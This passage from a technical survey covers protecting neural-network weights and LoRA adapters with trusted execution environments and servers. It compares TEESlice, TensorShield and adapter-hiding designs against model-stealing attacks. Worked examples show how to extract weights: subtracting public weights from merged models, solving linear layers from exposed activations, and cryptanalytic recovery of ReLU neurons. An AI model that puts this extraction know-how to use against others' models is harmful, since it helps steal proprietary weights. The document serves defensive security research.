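The individual results for hiding the last layers show why an owner can't rely on the averages to decide how much to shield. Each entry is the share of the computation that had to run in the TEE to stop model stealing.

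| Network | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | STL10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 100% | 39% | 39% |
| ResNet18 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| VGG16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69% |

AlexNet has the same layers in the same order in all four columns, but the share of work that needs shielding depends on the dataset. If an owner tested it on STL10 and then always shielded 39% of the work, the CIFAR10 version would be exposed, even though both versions sort photographs into ten categories. Applying the 100% found on CIFAR10 to the other two versions would keep all their work off the GPU, when more than half of it could safely run there.

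The size of the training set may explain part of the pattern. Zhang and colleagues limit the attacker to 1% of it, and STL10 and UTKFace are smaller than the two CIFAR datasets, so the attacker has fewer labelled examples for repairing the missing layers. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because ResNet18 and VGG16 also needed full protection on STL10.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that an owner would have to run the attacks on every combination of network and dataset to find the right amount to shield. They consider this too much work to be practical. The owner might also have to repeat it after retraining the model.

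### Does fine-tuning spread the private information everywhere?

Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to splitting the model after training. In all five schemes, the owner first trains the whole model on private data, so every layer already holds some private information when the model is split.

A little notation makes the argument easier to check. Let Pᵢ be the weights of layer *i* in the public checkpoint and Dᵢ the change that private training makes to them. The victim's weights are then

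Wᵢ = Pᵢ + Dᵢ

The attacker already has every Pᵢ, so hiding layer *i* withholds only Dᵢ. This hinders the attacker very little if Dᵢ is small or easy to relearn from the victim's answers. When fine-tuning has changed every layer, hiding a few leaves the changes to all the others exposed.

This account fits the results, but so does the possibility that the private information sits in a few layers and the five schemes picked the wrong ones. An earlier design, eNNclave, offers an indirect test. It keeps a private last layer in the TEE and uses layers from a public model for everything outside. If the last layer contained nearly everything of value, replacing the others would reduce accuracy only slightly. When Zhang and colleagues tried this design on their networks and datasets, accuracy fell by 34% on average, so private training must have made useful changes to the earlier layers.

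The size of that loss evidently varies. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy dropped by only 1.1% to 5.5% for the most efficient partitioned system in their comparison. That system was probably eNNclave, since they criticise it for trading accuracy for security. Public layers may suit some tasks well enough that most of the private value is in the final layers.

The notation also gives predictions for models with different training histories. Zhang and colleagues did not test these predictions, because all their victim models started from public checkpoints and had every layer trained.

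If the owner fine-tuned only a few layers, Dᵢ is zero in all the others, and exposing those gives the attacker only weights they could already download. If the owner hides every layer that changed, the attacker starts from the public checkpoint, as a black-box attacker does. The relative accuracy should therefore be close to 1.00×, provided the activations at the boundary don't reveal the hidden layers.

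Under this kind of training, Mo and colleagues' rule would be exactly right if only the last layers changed, and wrong if the changes were in the middle. The owner knows which weights they trained, so they don't need a general claim about "early" or "late" layers. The drawback is the loss of accuracy seen in eNNclave, which may be small or severe depending on the task.

When a model is trained from scratch, the attacker has no checkpoint to copy the hidden layers from and has to learn them. Layers from another network would be a poor substitute, even if that network did a similar job, because separately trained networks usually arrange their internal features differently. Hiding early or middle layers should therefore protect such a model better than it protected the fine-tuned ones.

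Shielding only the last layer probably would not prevent extraction, even if the model was trained from scratch. The attackers in Zhang and colleagues' tests started from a checkpoint trained to recognise other categories, so they presumably had to learn the last layer from their few hundred labels. They still stole accurate copies of models protected by DarkneTZ, because the exposed layers had already turned each photograph into features that made the categories easy to separate. The exposed layers of a model trained from scratch would do the same.

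Exposing layers also reveals more when a model was trained from scratch, since none of its weights are already public. A thief could use the exposed layers as the starting point for their own product, even without recovering the hidden ones, and a test of accuracy on the victim's original task would not detect this.

Researchers could test this diagnosis directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would train three versions of the same network, one from scratch, one by fine-tuning every layer and one by fine-tuning only a few layers, then hide the same layers in each version and run the same attack. If the diagnosis is right, the version with few changed layers should be safe whenever those layers are hidden, and the fully fine-tuned version should leak with almost any small set of hidden layers.

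### Ranking weights by how far they have moved

If the attacker lacks the changes made to the public checkpoint, a selection rule should measure those changes. *TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does roughly this. It selects individual tensors, the blocks of weights that make up a layer, rather than whole layers.

Testing every possible selection is out of the question. A network with 20 tensors has 2²⁰ possible selections, or about a million, and each test means training a substitute model. Sun and colleagues therefore give each tensor *k* a score:

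Iₖ = [ (1/n) Σᵢ (∂L/∂wᵢ) Δwᵢ ] × [ 1 − cos(A_victim, A_public) ]

The first bracket estimates how much the tensor contributed to learning. L is the network's error on its training data, n is the number of weights in the tensor, and Δwᵢ is the latest change to weight *i* during training. Multiplying Δwᵢ by the gradient ∂L/∂wᵢ estimates how that change affected the error. An existing method ranks tensors by a sum of this kind, but Sun and colleagues found that it tends to favour tensors with many weights. Dividing by n counteracts this tendency.

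The existing method has a second weakness for this purpose, which is that it can give a high rank to a tensor that the attacker could take from the checkpoint. The other bracket is meant to correct this using Grad-CAM, which shows which areas of an image most influenced a network's decision. A_victim and A_public are the Grad-CAM results for the victim and the public model, and the cosine measures how similar they are, with 1 meaning a perfect match. If the similarity is 0.95, the bracket equals 0.05 and the tensor's score falls almost to zero. If the similarity is 0.40, the bracket equals 0.60, so a tensor with the same learning contribution would score 12 times higher.

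The score only ranks the tensors. To decide how many to protect, the owner simulates an attack by building a substitute model, much as Zhang and colleagues did. The owner looks for a set of protected tensors that keeps the substitute's accuracy within a set margin, such as one percentage point, of what an attacker achieves when the whole model is hidden. TensorShield in effect automates the search that Zhang and colleagues thought would take too much computation, using the ranking to avoid testing most combinations.

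Sun and colleagues tested the method with four networks and four datasets on two hardware platforms. They report that it protected the models almost as well as hiding everything and ran 5.85 times faster on average than systems that protect every layer. Compared with DarkneTZ and Serdab, it reduced the stolen copy's accuracy by 28.54% on average and the accuracy of membership inference by 23.15%.

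These results are compatible with the large fractions that Zhang and colleagues found. Their tests added layers from one end, added weights in order of size or drew layers at random, which does not rule out that a better method could find a small set. Private information can be present in every layer and still matter much more in some than in others.

TensorShield picks its tensors by running a simulated attack until that attack fails, so it should do well against the same kind of attack. A thief who makes more queries or trains the substitute differently might need fewer of the hidden tensors than the simulation suggests. TensorShield also leaves some protected tensors on the accelerator in disguised form when that is faster, so its security depends partly on the disguise. It masks only the activations it identifies as revealing membership, which may leave others readable at the boundary.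 An adaptive test by another team would be much better evidence of its security.

Grad-CAM was developed for image classifiers, so measuring how far a language model's behaviour has moved from the checkpoint's would probably require a different method. The simulated attack would be easier to apply to language models.

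## Training a small private part on a public backbone

If the earlier schemes fail because private training changes every layer, an owner can decide before training which layers the private data can change. This is called partition before training. The owner downloads a public checkpoint, freezes its weights, and runs this network, the backbone, on the accelerator. The owner then trains a few small new layers on the private data and keeps all of them in the TEE. In the notation of the previous section, Dᵢ is zero for every exposed layer.

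The hard part is making the new layers small enough to fit in the TEE while achieving most of the accuracy gain that retraining the whole network would give.

### Why a private last part is often too little

The simplest version puts the private layers at the end. *eNNclave* (Schlögl and Böhme, 2020) tested this on tasks from several domains and described the accuracy as close to that of a network whose weights are all private. This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues, who measured an average accuracy loss of 34% with the same design.

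The choice of task may explain much of the disagreement. *NetTailor* (Morgado and Vasconcelos, 2019) compared ways of adapting a public network to five image collections. A simple classifier trained on the output of a frozen ResNet50 averaged 63.05%. The paper's own method, which also leaves the public weights unchanged but adds small layers throughout the network, averaged 84.47%. The difference was about 10 points on flowers (85.99% against 95.79%) and nearly 38 on car models (52.80% against 90.56%). A network trained on everyday objects presumably discards many of the details that distinguish one car model from another, which a new last layer cannot recover.

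### Slices alongside the backbone

Morgado and Vasconcelos designed NetTailor to let a robot or phone handle many recognition tasks with one shared network and a small set of extra layers for each task. Their work did not address security, but Zhang and colleagues saw that the extra layers could also serve as the secret part of a partitioned model, and built TEESlice on the same structure.

They call each extra layer a slice. It takes the output of one backbone layer and adds its own result to the output of a later one. TEESlice starts with a slice between every pair of backbone layers that are less than three layers apart. In the four-layer photo classifier, the third activation becomes

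a₃ = α₃G₃(a₂) + α₂S₂(a₂) + α₁S₁(a₁)

where G₃ is the public third layer, S₂ and S₁ are private slices, and the α values are importance numbers between 0 and 1. Training sets these numbers together with the slices' weights. A slice with a small α has little effect on the result.

Slices are small because they have only one weight for each pair of input and output channels. A standard ResNet block has two 3 × 3 convolutions, or 18 weights per pair, so a slice is about an eighteenth of the size. Unlike a private last layer, a slice can still correct the backbone's features partway through, so that later public layers work on the corrected features.

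NetTailor trains the slices to minimise

classification error + γ₁ × expected computation + γ₂ × distance from the teacher

The "teacher" is an ordinary copy of the network that the owner fine-tuned in full. The last term penalizes differences between the slices' activations and the teacher's at every layer, and the two γ values weight the penalties. Without the teacher, accuracy fell noticeably on two of the three datasets that Morgado and Vasconcelos studied in detail.

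The computation penalty suits a robot better than a TEE. It counts a public block as about 20 times as much computation as a slice, so training tends to drop public blocks and keep slices. On a partitioned device, however, the public blocks are the faster part because they run on the accelerator. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second stage that removes slices.

### Removing slices until accuracy suffers

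The owner needs a target, which comes from the accuracy of an ordinary, fully fine-tuned victim model:

lowest acceptable accuracy = (1 − 0.01) × victim's accuracy

The procedure first deletes every slice whose importance number is below 0.05. It then works in rounds. If the current model beats the target, the procedure saves it, removes the few slices with the smallest importance numbers and retrains the rest. Otherwise, it trains the model for another round without removing anything. The result is the last model saved.

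This loop doesn't measure security, because TEESlice hides everything that private training produced and the loop only has to find how small that part can be. TensorShield, by contrast, has to simulate a model-stealing attack to decide how much to hide. A badly chosen setting in TEESlice would make the model slower or less accurate, but it wouldn't expose any more private weights.

Zhang and colleagues trained TEESlice for the same total time as an ordinary victim model. An owner would have to train both, because TEESlice's accuracy target depends on the trained ordinary model.

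### What runs where

The slices and the backbone's non-linear steps run in the TEE, while the backbone's linear layers run on the GPU. The TEE masks each activation with a one-time pad before sending it to the GPU, and can check that the GPU computed correctly.

Masking the inputs to a public layer protects the slices, which would otherwise be easy to steal. A slice is essentially a linear map, so anyone who sees enough of its inputs and outputs can solve for its weights. For example, a slice with 64 input channels applies the same weights at every position in the image, so an activation with 16 × 16 positions supplies 256 equations for the 64 unknown weights behind each output channel. An attacker who could read the activations on both sides of the slice might need only one photograph. The claim that the exposed part contains nothing private therefore applies only to the weights, and the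 design depends on the masks to protect everything else.

### How much the thief gained

Zhang and colleagues ran their three-phase attack on TEESlice in the same 12 cases as the older schemes. The stolen copies averaged 29.1% accuracy, compared with 24.3% for the black-box baseline and 84.2% with no shielding. The attack closed about 8% of the gap between the black-box and unshielded results, compared with 82% to 91% against the older schemes. Membership inference did no better than guessing in any of the cases.

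Relative accuracy averaged 1.23× but ranged from 0.71× to 2.11×. The highest ratio came from VGG16 on CIFAR10, where the copy reached 30.87% against a baseline of 14.62%. TEESlice used ResNet18 as its backbone in every case, even when replacing a VGG16, while the black-box attacker started from a public VGG16. The high ratio therefore partly reflects how well two different networks learn from a few hundred labels, and probably doesn't indicate a leak.

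A fairer comparison uses the attacker who knows only the backbone. That attacker averaged 31.2% over the 12 cases, slightly more than the attacker who also knew where the slices were (29.1%).

A model built around a frozen public network may also be slightly easier to imitate by starting from that network, and hiding the backbone would not change this. When the victim was a ResNet18, the attacker who knew only the backbone beat the black-box baseline on all four datasets, averaging 31.9% against 25.6%. The two attackers differed only in which model's answers they copied. The evidence is weak, however, because the test with up to 30,000 queries found no significant difference on CIFAR100.

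The results on BART, the language model, look even better for the owner but are weaker evidence. Copies stolen from TEESlice averaged 55.49% accuracy over three text tasks, against 56.05% for the black-box baseline and 81.46% with no shielding. On two of the tasks the black-box copy did no better than a coin toss, so the attack was too weak to reveal a small leak. Zhang and colleagues reported only the thief's accuracy in this test, not that of the protected BART itself.

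### How much had to be hidden

On average, the slices accounted for 4.95% of the computation, compared with the 82% to 95% that the older selection rules needed to stop model stealing. The slices' share ranged from 0.34% for VGG16 on CIFAR10 to 12.48% for AlexNet on both CIFAR datasets.

*TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, added ResNet34 and VGG19 as victim models, which brought the number of cases to 20. The average hidden share fell to 3.44%, and the average relative accuracy of the stolen copies rose to 1.32×. On CIFAR100, the hidden share was 5.33% for ResNet18 and 2.56% for ResNet34, yet both protected versions used exactly 56.92 MB of secure memory. The slices were probably the same size, and the percentage halved because the original ResNet34 needs about twice as much computation as the original ResNet18. This fits the figures better than the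 paper's suggestion that deeper models need proportionally smaller slices.

### Accuracy of the protected model

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when a TEESlice model replaced each ordinary victim model.

| Victim | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | STL10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | +2.66 | +5.50 | +3.63 | −0.50 |
| ResNet18 | −1.82 | −3.15 | −1.29 | +1.27 |
| ResNet34 | +0.64 | −4.47 | −2.07 | +1.86 |
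| VGG16 | +1.44 | +0.08 | −0.25 | +0.27 |
| VGG19 | +0.22 | +1.77 | +1.08 | −0.50 |

Li and colleagues excluded AlexNet, which improved because ResNet18 is a better network. For the remaining networks, they reported an average relative loss of 0.34% and no significant difference between the two sets of models (p = 0.75). But that average combines gains on the VGG networks with losses on the ResNets.

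Five of the 20 models miss the 1% tolerance, and all five replaced a ResNet. For ResNet18 on CIFAR100, accuracy fell from 79.94% to 76.79%, short of the 79.14% target. ResNet34 on the same dataset lost 4.5 points. The removal procedure should not have saved these models. Perhaps it checked accuracy during training on different images from those in the final test, or the authors relaxed the target when no model could meet it.

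The two CIFAR100 results, 76.79% and 76.53%, are close, which may mean that this backbone can reach at most about 77% on the task with slices of this kind. A larger backbone might raise that limit. It would reduce security only slightly, since the backbone is public anyway, but the TEE would have to run more non-linear steps and mask more activations.

### The extension to transformers

For large language models, Li and colleagues use LoRA adapters as the slices. They found importance numbers hard to train in such large networks, so they score each adapter by the sum of the absolute values of its weights. As before, they remove the lowest-scoring adapters in rounds.

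Li and colleagues present this as protection for language models, but they tested it on vision transformers, which classify images. The remaining adapters took up only 0.089% of the computation on average, and the models lost only about 0.2% of their accuracy. Li and colleagues didn't report a model-stealing attack on these networks, so the claim that the networks are as safe as a fully hidden model rests only on the design argument.

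Attention causes a further problem. It multiplies activations by each other, and the TEE cannot cheaply remove one-time pads from such a product. Li and colleagues propose training the model on a blend:

β × ordinary attention + (1 − β) × linear attention

Linear attention multiplies activations only by fixed weights, which the pads can handle. A penalty during training pushes β down, and the owner then replaces ordinary attention with linear attention wherever β is small. According to the paper, replacing all of it would greatly reduce accuracy. The reported results do not show how much was replaced.

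This step could also undermine the scheme, which depends on exposing only public weights. The linear attention has new weights, which the proposed training adjusts on the owner's task. If the owner trains them on private data and then runs them on the GPU, the exposed part is no longer purely public, because the pads hide activations but not weights. The owner could avoid this by first training the linear attention on public data and then freezing it.

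### What the design can protect

An attacker learns nothing private from weights that the owner downloaded and never changed. This holds for any attack, dataset or query budget, and none of the older selection rules offers the same assurance. The device might still reveal a little through the model's structure, such as which slices were kept, but the attacker in the main test already knew the structure and gained nothing from it.

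The method needs a public backbone that suits the task. Morgado and Vasconcelos got good results on paintings and sketches with a network trained on photographs, so the match need not be close. Nobody has shown that small slices would be enough for data with no good public model, such as readings from specialised industrial sensors. The owner also has to train a new model, so TEESlice can protect an existing model only if the owner still has the training data.

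The same division can work without a TEE. In *Gecko* (2026), the user's device runs a frozen public backbone and collects features from several of its levels, which should lose less information than using the last layer alone. The device encrypts these features and sends them to a server, which runs the private part on the encrypted data. This keeps the private weights off the device and hides the input from the server, but it requires a network connection. The user decrypts the result and sees a probability for every label, which gives a thief more to learn from than the single label that TEESlice returns.

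Both designs protect only what the owner has added to somebody else's model. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its customer records could use either one. Neither would protect a base model that a company had trained itself, because using that model as the public backbone would expose it.

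## Keeping fine-tuned adapters secret

Many owners of language models already have a small private part attached to a public backbone, without having planned it for security. They fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the method that TEESlice borrows for transformers. LoRA freezes a layer's public weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. For an input x, the layer computes

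h = Wx + BAx

The two thin matrices, A and B, make up the adapter. If the weight matrix W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16, so together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many as W. For a square layer of width *d* and an adapter of rank *r*, this fraction is 2*r*/*d*.

The computation shrinks by the same factor if the device multiplies x by A first and then by B. This reduction exists only while the adapter stays separate from W, and *CaraServe* (2024), a system for serving adapted models, relies on it.

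An owner can therefore ship W openly and hide only B and A. The main decision is where the adapter should run.

| Where the adapter is | What the device's owner can read | Extra work for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Merged into the shipped weights | W + BA | None |
| In a TEE on the device | W and whatever crosses the boundary | A trip into the TEE at each adapted point |
| On a server | W and whatever the server sends back | A network trip at each adapted point, unless the private part comes last |

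### Merging hides nothing

Merging is the ordinary way to ship an adapted model. According to *S-LoRA* (2023), another serving system, the original LoRA paper suggests it because the merged matrix W′ = W + BA runs exactly as fast as W alone. An owner might hope that the adapter disappears among the 16.8 million other numbers. But the attacker can download W, and

W′ − W = BA

Suppose W has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 5), and the merged matrix has the rows (5, 0) and (6, 3). Subtracting W from the merged matrix leaves the rows (2, −1) and (4, −2). The second row is twice the first, so the thief can store the difference as a column (1, 2) times a row (2, −1), which is a rank-1 adapter.

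In practice, a standard factorisation called the singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the thin matrices. *PHLoRA* (2025) uses this subtraction and factorisation to turn ordinary fine-tuned models into adapters without training data. The thief's B and A may differ from the owner's, since (2, 4) times (1, −0.5) gives the same product as before, but only the product affects the layer's output. *W2T* (2026), which analyses adapters by their weights, shows that the SVD of the product is essentially the same whichever pair produced it.

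If the owner rounds W′ to fewer bits before shipping it, the difference also contains rounding errors, so the thief recovers only an approximate adapter. But the thief can use W′ without extracting the adapter. Extracting it also gives the thief a small file to pass on to anyone with the public model.

### Adapters in a TEE

Alternatively, the accelerator can compute Wx while the TEE computes BAx. An attacker who saw x and BAx unmasked could solve for BA, as with TEESlice's slices, so the TEE also has to add the two results and mask what it sends to the accelerator.

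*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes LoRATEE, a 2025 design for serving many customers' adapters, as running the adapters and non-linear steps in the TEE while the GPU runs the public linear layers on masked data. LoRATEE's evaluation mainly measured efficiency and used SGX's simulation mode, which imitates an enclave in software, so the results give little evidence about a real enclave's speed or security.

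*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) paired a real SGX enclave with an RTX 4090 GPU. The enclave held the adapters and the attention and feed-forward weights, and one-time pads masked the data that passed between the enclave and the GPU. The prototype, a LLaMA-2 cut down to four layers, generated 8.44 tokens per second, compared with 17.40 on the GPU alone and 1.81 in the enclave alone. These speeds are hard to apply to other designs because the paper is inconsistent about the split. Its summary puts the non-linear steps in the enclave, but its list of components puts the activation functions on the GPU.

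The security test is weaker still, because nobody tried to recover the adapter from what the GPU could see. Nayan and colleagues instead trained a copy from the model's outputs and found that their defences reduced its similarity to the original, with 56.4% of its tokens matching. But an attacker who uses only outputs gets the same information wherever the weights are. The defences also included random changes to the outputs, which probably explain the reduction.

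Li, Ma and Yan avoid the boundary by putting both the public model and the adapter inside the TEE. They use Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which isolate an entire virtual machine on a server. They treat the cloud company that runs the server as the attacker, and customers send their prompts over an encrypted connection. The adapter's owner checks a remote attestation before releasing the key that decrypts the adapter.

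The adapter has rank 16 and modifies seven matrices in each of the 28 layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The task was to extract a customer's requirements from conversations about hotels and restaurants. The adapted model got every detail right in 60% of 400 conversations, compared with 62% on an ordinary GPU, a difference that could be due to chance. The protected service took 0.94% longer than the same model running inside the same TEE, so this figure excludes the overhead of TDX itself.

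Li, Ma and Yan tested whether someone could tamper with the service. Both a modified program and modified start-up settings failed the attestation check before either party had sent any secrets. They did not try to extract the adapter, and their threat model excludes side channels and copying through outputs. The server's security software was out of date by Intel's standards. A strict policy would have blocked the release of the key, so they relaxed the policy for the experiments.

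*LoREnc* (2026) keeps only the keys in the TEE and ships encrypted adapters with a partly encrypted base model. It considers attackers who lack the keys and try to restore the weights by fine-tuning or with existing recovery methods. It claims practical resistance to these attackers but offers no proof. Like any encrypted model file, the adapter is exposed if the device decrypts it into ordinary memory for the accelerator.

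### Adapters on a server

*Practical Secure Inference Algorithm for Fine-tuned Large Language Model* (Zhang, Zheng and Bao, 2025) puts the public model on the user's device and the adapter on a server. The adapter modifies only the attention layers. Whenever the computation reaches an adapted matrix, the device encrypts the activation and sends it to the server, which applies the adapter without decrypting it. The device then decrypts the result and continues. With ChatGLM2-6B, a model with about six billion weights, inference took 1.61 seconds per token.

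The encryption hides the user's text from the server but does not protect the adapter, because the user can read each decrypted result. Zhang, Zheng and Bao acknowledge that an attacker could easily compute the adapter's low-rank matrices from these results. They therefore alter the adapter's computation, which they argue makes recovering the weights as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that much modern cryptography relies on. The protection depends on that argument, which other researchers would need to check for the altered layer as built.

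The number of network trips is a serious obstacle for this kind of design. Li, Ma and Yan's adapter modifies seven matrices per layer, but three of them share one input and two others share another, so each layer would need only four trips, or 112 per token over 28 layers. At 20 milliseconds per trip, the network alone would add 2.2 seconds per token. Adapting only the query and value matrices, which share an input, would reduce this to 28 trips and about 0.6 seconds.

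The same pattern takes much less time inside one machine. Nayan and colleagues measured 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds to move a block of data from the GPU to the main processor, so 112 such transfers would take roughly 22 to 34 milliseconds.

Sending less data between the two parts of a model doesn't eliminate the round trips. *PrivateLoRA For Efficient Privacy Preserving LLM* (2023) reduces traffic by over 95% by sending low-rank activations, which at rank 16 could mean 16 numbers instead of 4,096. It uses the opposite arrangement, with the private part on the user's device and the shared model in the cloud, to keep the user's data local.

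Another way to reduce the trips is to never return data from the private part of the model to the public part. *CryptPEFT* (2025) imposes this rule and introduces a new kind of adapter to suit it. In *MPC-Minimized Secure LLM Inference* (2024), the user's device runs the public layers and sends one activation per generated token. The private layers then run under secure multi-party computation, in which two parties jointly compute a result without showing each other their inputs. This again has the drawback of a private last part, which can greatly reduce accuracy on some tasks.

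### Copying an adapter from intermediate values

Other teams seem to have published no attacks on these particular designs. The closest evidence comes from Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeilTune*, who attacked three protocols for training adapters. In these protocols, a company trains its adapter on examples that belong to someone else. The company never sees the examples, but the data's owner sees some of the model's intermediate results at each step. (Offsite-tuning, which a later section describes, lets the data's owner hold the adapter instead.)

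The attacker here is the data's owner, who trains a new adapter with the same structure until it produces the same intermediate results (activations) as the original for the same inputs. Xie and colleagues found that with RoBERTa-large, an older language model, the activations from one batch of 32 examples were enough to train a copy that gave the same label as the original on 99.2% of test examples.

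An attacker who saw only the model's scores for each label reached about 94%, but had to slip extra public sentences into the batches. An attacker who used only the ordinary training examples gained little or nothing from the scores.

If a split model exposes activations after an adapted layer, the device's owner gets the same kind of information at inference and can choose as many inputs as they like. I therefore expect any adapter whose results leave the TEE unmasked to be easy to copy, even if nobody can read its weights.

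Masking would not stop an attacker who needs only the final outputs. *StolenLoRA* (2025) copies adapted image models by querying them with synthetic pictures, and works even when the copy uses a different backbone. The paper proposes varying the deployed adapters as a defence but calls this preliminary.

### Rank, swapping and revocation

A higher-rank adapter gives fine-tuning more freedom but takes up more secure memory. For Llama2-7B, *Predictive-LoRA* (2025) puts a rank-8 adapter at about 13 MB and a rank-64 adapter at over 100 MB. The smaller one would fit in the 16 mebibytes of secure memory that Mo and colleagues give for typical edge devices, but would leave little room for activations.

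Small models also have this problem. The share 2*r*/*d* rises as layers get narrower, and owners often compress the public weights more than the private ones. Li, Ma and Yan's encrypted adapter is 51.40 MiB, about 13% of the size of their 4-bit base model.

Keeping the adapter separate also takes extra time, even without a TEE. *Sparse High Rank Adapters* (2024) cites a slowdown of up to 30%, although the adapter adds only 0.78% more arithmetic. Nayan and colleagues similarly found that an adapter took about 0.11 seconds on their GPU, while a full linear layer took 0.10 to 0.25 seconds, although the adapter used much less energy. Small operations presumably spend most of their time on fixed overhead, such as starting the computation and moving data.

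The owner can change adapters without replacing the model. One public base can serve many customers, each with their own adapter, and stealing one adapter doesn't reveal the others. According to *Predictive-LoRA*, loading a rank-64 adapter for Llama2-7B from a server's main memory onto its GPU takes 28 to 45 milliseconds. A TEE would also have to decrypt the adapter and check that it is the right one. Switching between merged adapters is harder on a phone, because the device has to rewrite much of the model's weights each time.

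Access to an adapter is easiest to revoke on a server, where the owner can refuse the next request. IBM Developer describes a system that checks, for each query, which adapters the user may activate. A TEE that already has the key can keep using the adapter offline unless the owner makes it fetch a new key regularly, but this removes some of the benefit of local inference. Li, Ma and Yan leave both key replacement and the use of several adapters to future work. If the adapter has been merged into the model, the owner cannot revoke it once the customer has copied the weights.

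### When hiding the adapter is enough

An owner should measure how much fine-tuning improved the model before hiding the adapter. In Li, Ma and Yan's test, the public model without the adapter got 14.25% of the conversations completely right, even with three worked examples in each prompt. With the adapter, it got 62% completely right on the same kind of hardware.

But a competitor could train its own adapter. Li, Ma and Yan trained theirs on 3,000 conversations from a public dataset, as a stand-in for a company's private data. Anyone could download the same conversations and probably train a similar adapter without attacking the TEE.

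Xie and colleagues compared the attacks with a model that the data's owner trained on their own examples, without access to the protocol. On three of the four tasks, this local model agreed with the company's adapter on up to 92.2% of test inputs, while the stronger attack reached at least 93.9%. The attack's advantage was much larger on the fourth, harder task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. There, the local model reached at most 72.4% and the attack 82.9% to 93.0%.

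The data's owner had the exact examples used in training, so a competitor with only similar data might do worse. An owner can estimate the risk by training an adapter on data a competitor could plausibly collect and comparing it with the private one. If the two perform about equally well, protecting the private adapter with a TEE or a server gains the owner very little for the expense. Secrecy is most worthwhile when the training data are hard to obtain, such as years of a company's own repair records, and the customer can't easily recreate them by querying the model.

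## What crosses the boundary and how to hide it

An attacker who can read the activations going into and out of a slice or an adapter can easily copy it, and the same danger applies to any layer in a TEE. The owner therefore has to decide what may cross the boundary in plain form, as well as which weights to hide.

### Solving for a linear layer

Suppose the TEE hides one linear layer and returns its results unprotected. The attacker writes each recorded input as a row of a matrix X and each output as a row of Y, so that

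Y = XW

Only W is secret. If X is square and no row of X is a linear combination of the others, then W = X⁻¹Y.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. The attacker sees the input (1, 2) produce (0, 7) and the input (3, 1) produce (5, 6). The two weights behind the first output must satisfy

w₁ + 2w₂ = 0

3w₁ + w₂ = 5

so w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The same steps for the second output give 1 and 3, and W therefore has the rows (2, 1) and (−1, 3). If the second input had been (2, 4), it would have told the attacker nothing new, because it is twice the first.

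Each pair gives one equation for every output, so the number of pairs needed depends only on the layer's number of inputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16.8 million weights needs 4,096 independent pairs, or 4,097 if it has a bias. A transformer applies the layer to every token, so a few long documents might be enough. In practice the attacker would collect extra pairs and look for the best fit, because rounding adds small errors and real activations are often similar to each other.

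An attacker who tampers with the device can extract weights more directly. If they replace the activation sent to the TEE with (1, 0), the TEE returns the first row of W.

### When the hidden part is not linear

Most hidden layers also apply a non-linear function. A common one, ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces negative numbers with zero. A positive output still gives an exact equation, but a zero shows only that the sum was not positive. The attacker can solve for each output separately, using the inputs that made it positive. If half the inputs do, collecting the 4,097 equations takes about 8,200 pairs.

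This no longer works when the TEE hides several layers in a row, because the attacker cannot see the activations between them. Attention causes a similar problem, since it multiplies together numbers that different weights produced. Li and colleagues describe what an attacker would do instead, which is to train a replacement on the recorded pairs. If R is the replacement, training minimises the average of

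‖R(x) − y‖²

Recorded activations give an attacker much more information than labels do. An activation with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits, compared with fewer than seven for a label from 100 categories.

Descriptions of this attack are easier to find than experiments with a real TEE. In *MirrorNet*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested a simple version on LeNet-5, a small image classifier. They replaced its last layer with a random one and retrained the network on 1% of the CIFAR10 dataset. It regained its original accuracy within 20 passes through the data. That accuracy was only about 63%, so it was not a hard target to match. But the test used no recorded outputs from the missing layer, and an attacker who had them would presumably need even less data. Xie and colleagues copied the adapters from a single batch of activations, which supports the same conclusion.

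### Recovering ReLU networks exactly

Another line of research treats the weights like a secret key and tries to compute them. These cryptanalytic attacks use the fact that a ReLU network is linear except where one of its neurons switches on or off. (A neuron is one output of a layer, with its own row of weights.)

Suppose a hidden neuron computes max(0, 3x₁ − x₂ − 1) and the network multiplies the result by 2. The output is flat on one side of the line 3x₁ − x₂ = 1, and on the other it changes by 6 per unit of x₁ and by −2 per unit of x₂. The attacker varies the input along a path, finds the point where the slope changes, and measures the change as (6, −2), which is a multiple of the neuron's weights (3, −1).

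The attacker now knows the ratios between the neuron's weights, called its signature, but not its sign, which determines the side of the line where the neuron is active. Once they have found the sign of every neuron in the layer, they can compute the layer's output and start on the next layer. They don't need to know the scale of the weights, because the next layer's weights can compensate for it.

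An attacker who sees more of the outputs can recover the weights more accurately. If the same neuron also feeds a second output with weight −1, the slope of that output changes by (−3, 1), again a multiple of (3, −1). Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, combined all the outputs to average out rounding errors, which improved the recovered weights most clearly in 32-bit arithmetic.

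According to Abad and colleagues, the modern form of the attack dates from 2020, when finding the signs was still the main obstacle in deep networks. Later methods avoided an exponentially long search, and researchers then extended the attack to models that return only labels. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports extracting networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 inputs, but these inputs were random numbers rather than pictures like those the networks were trained on.

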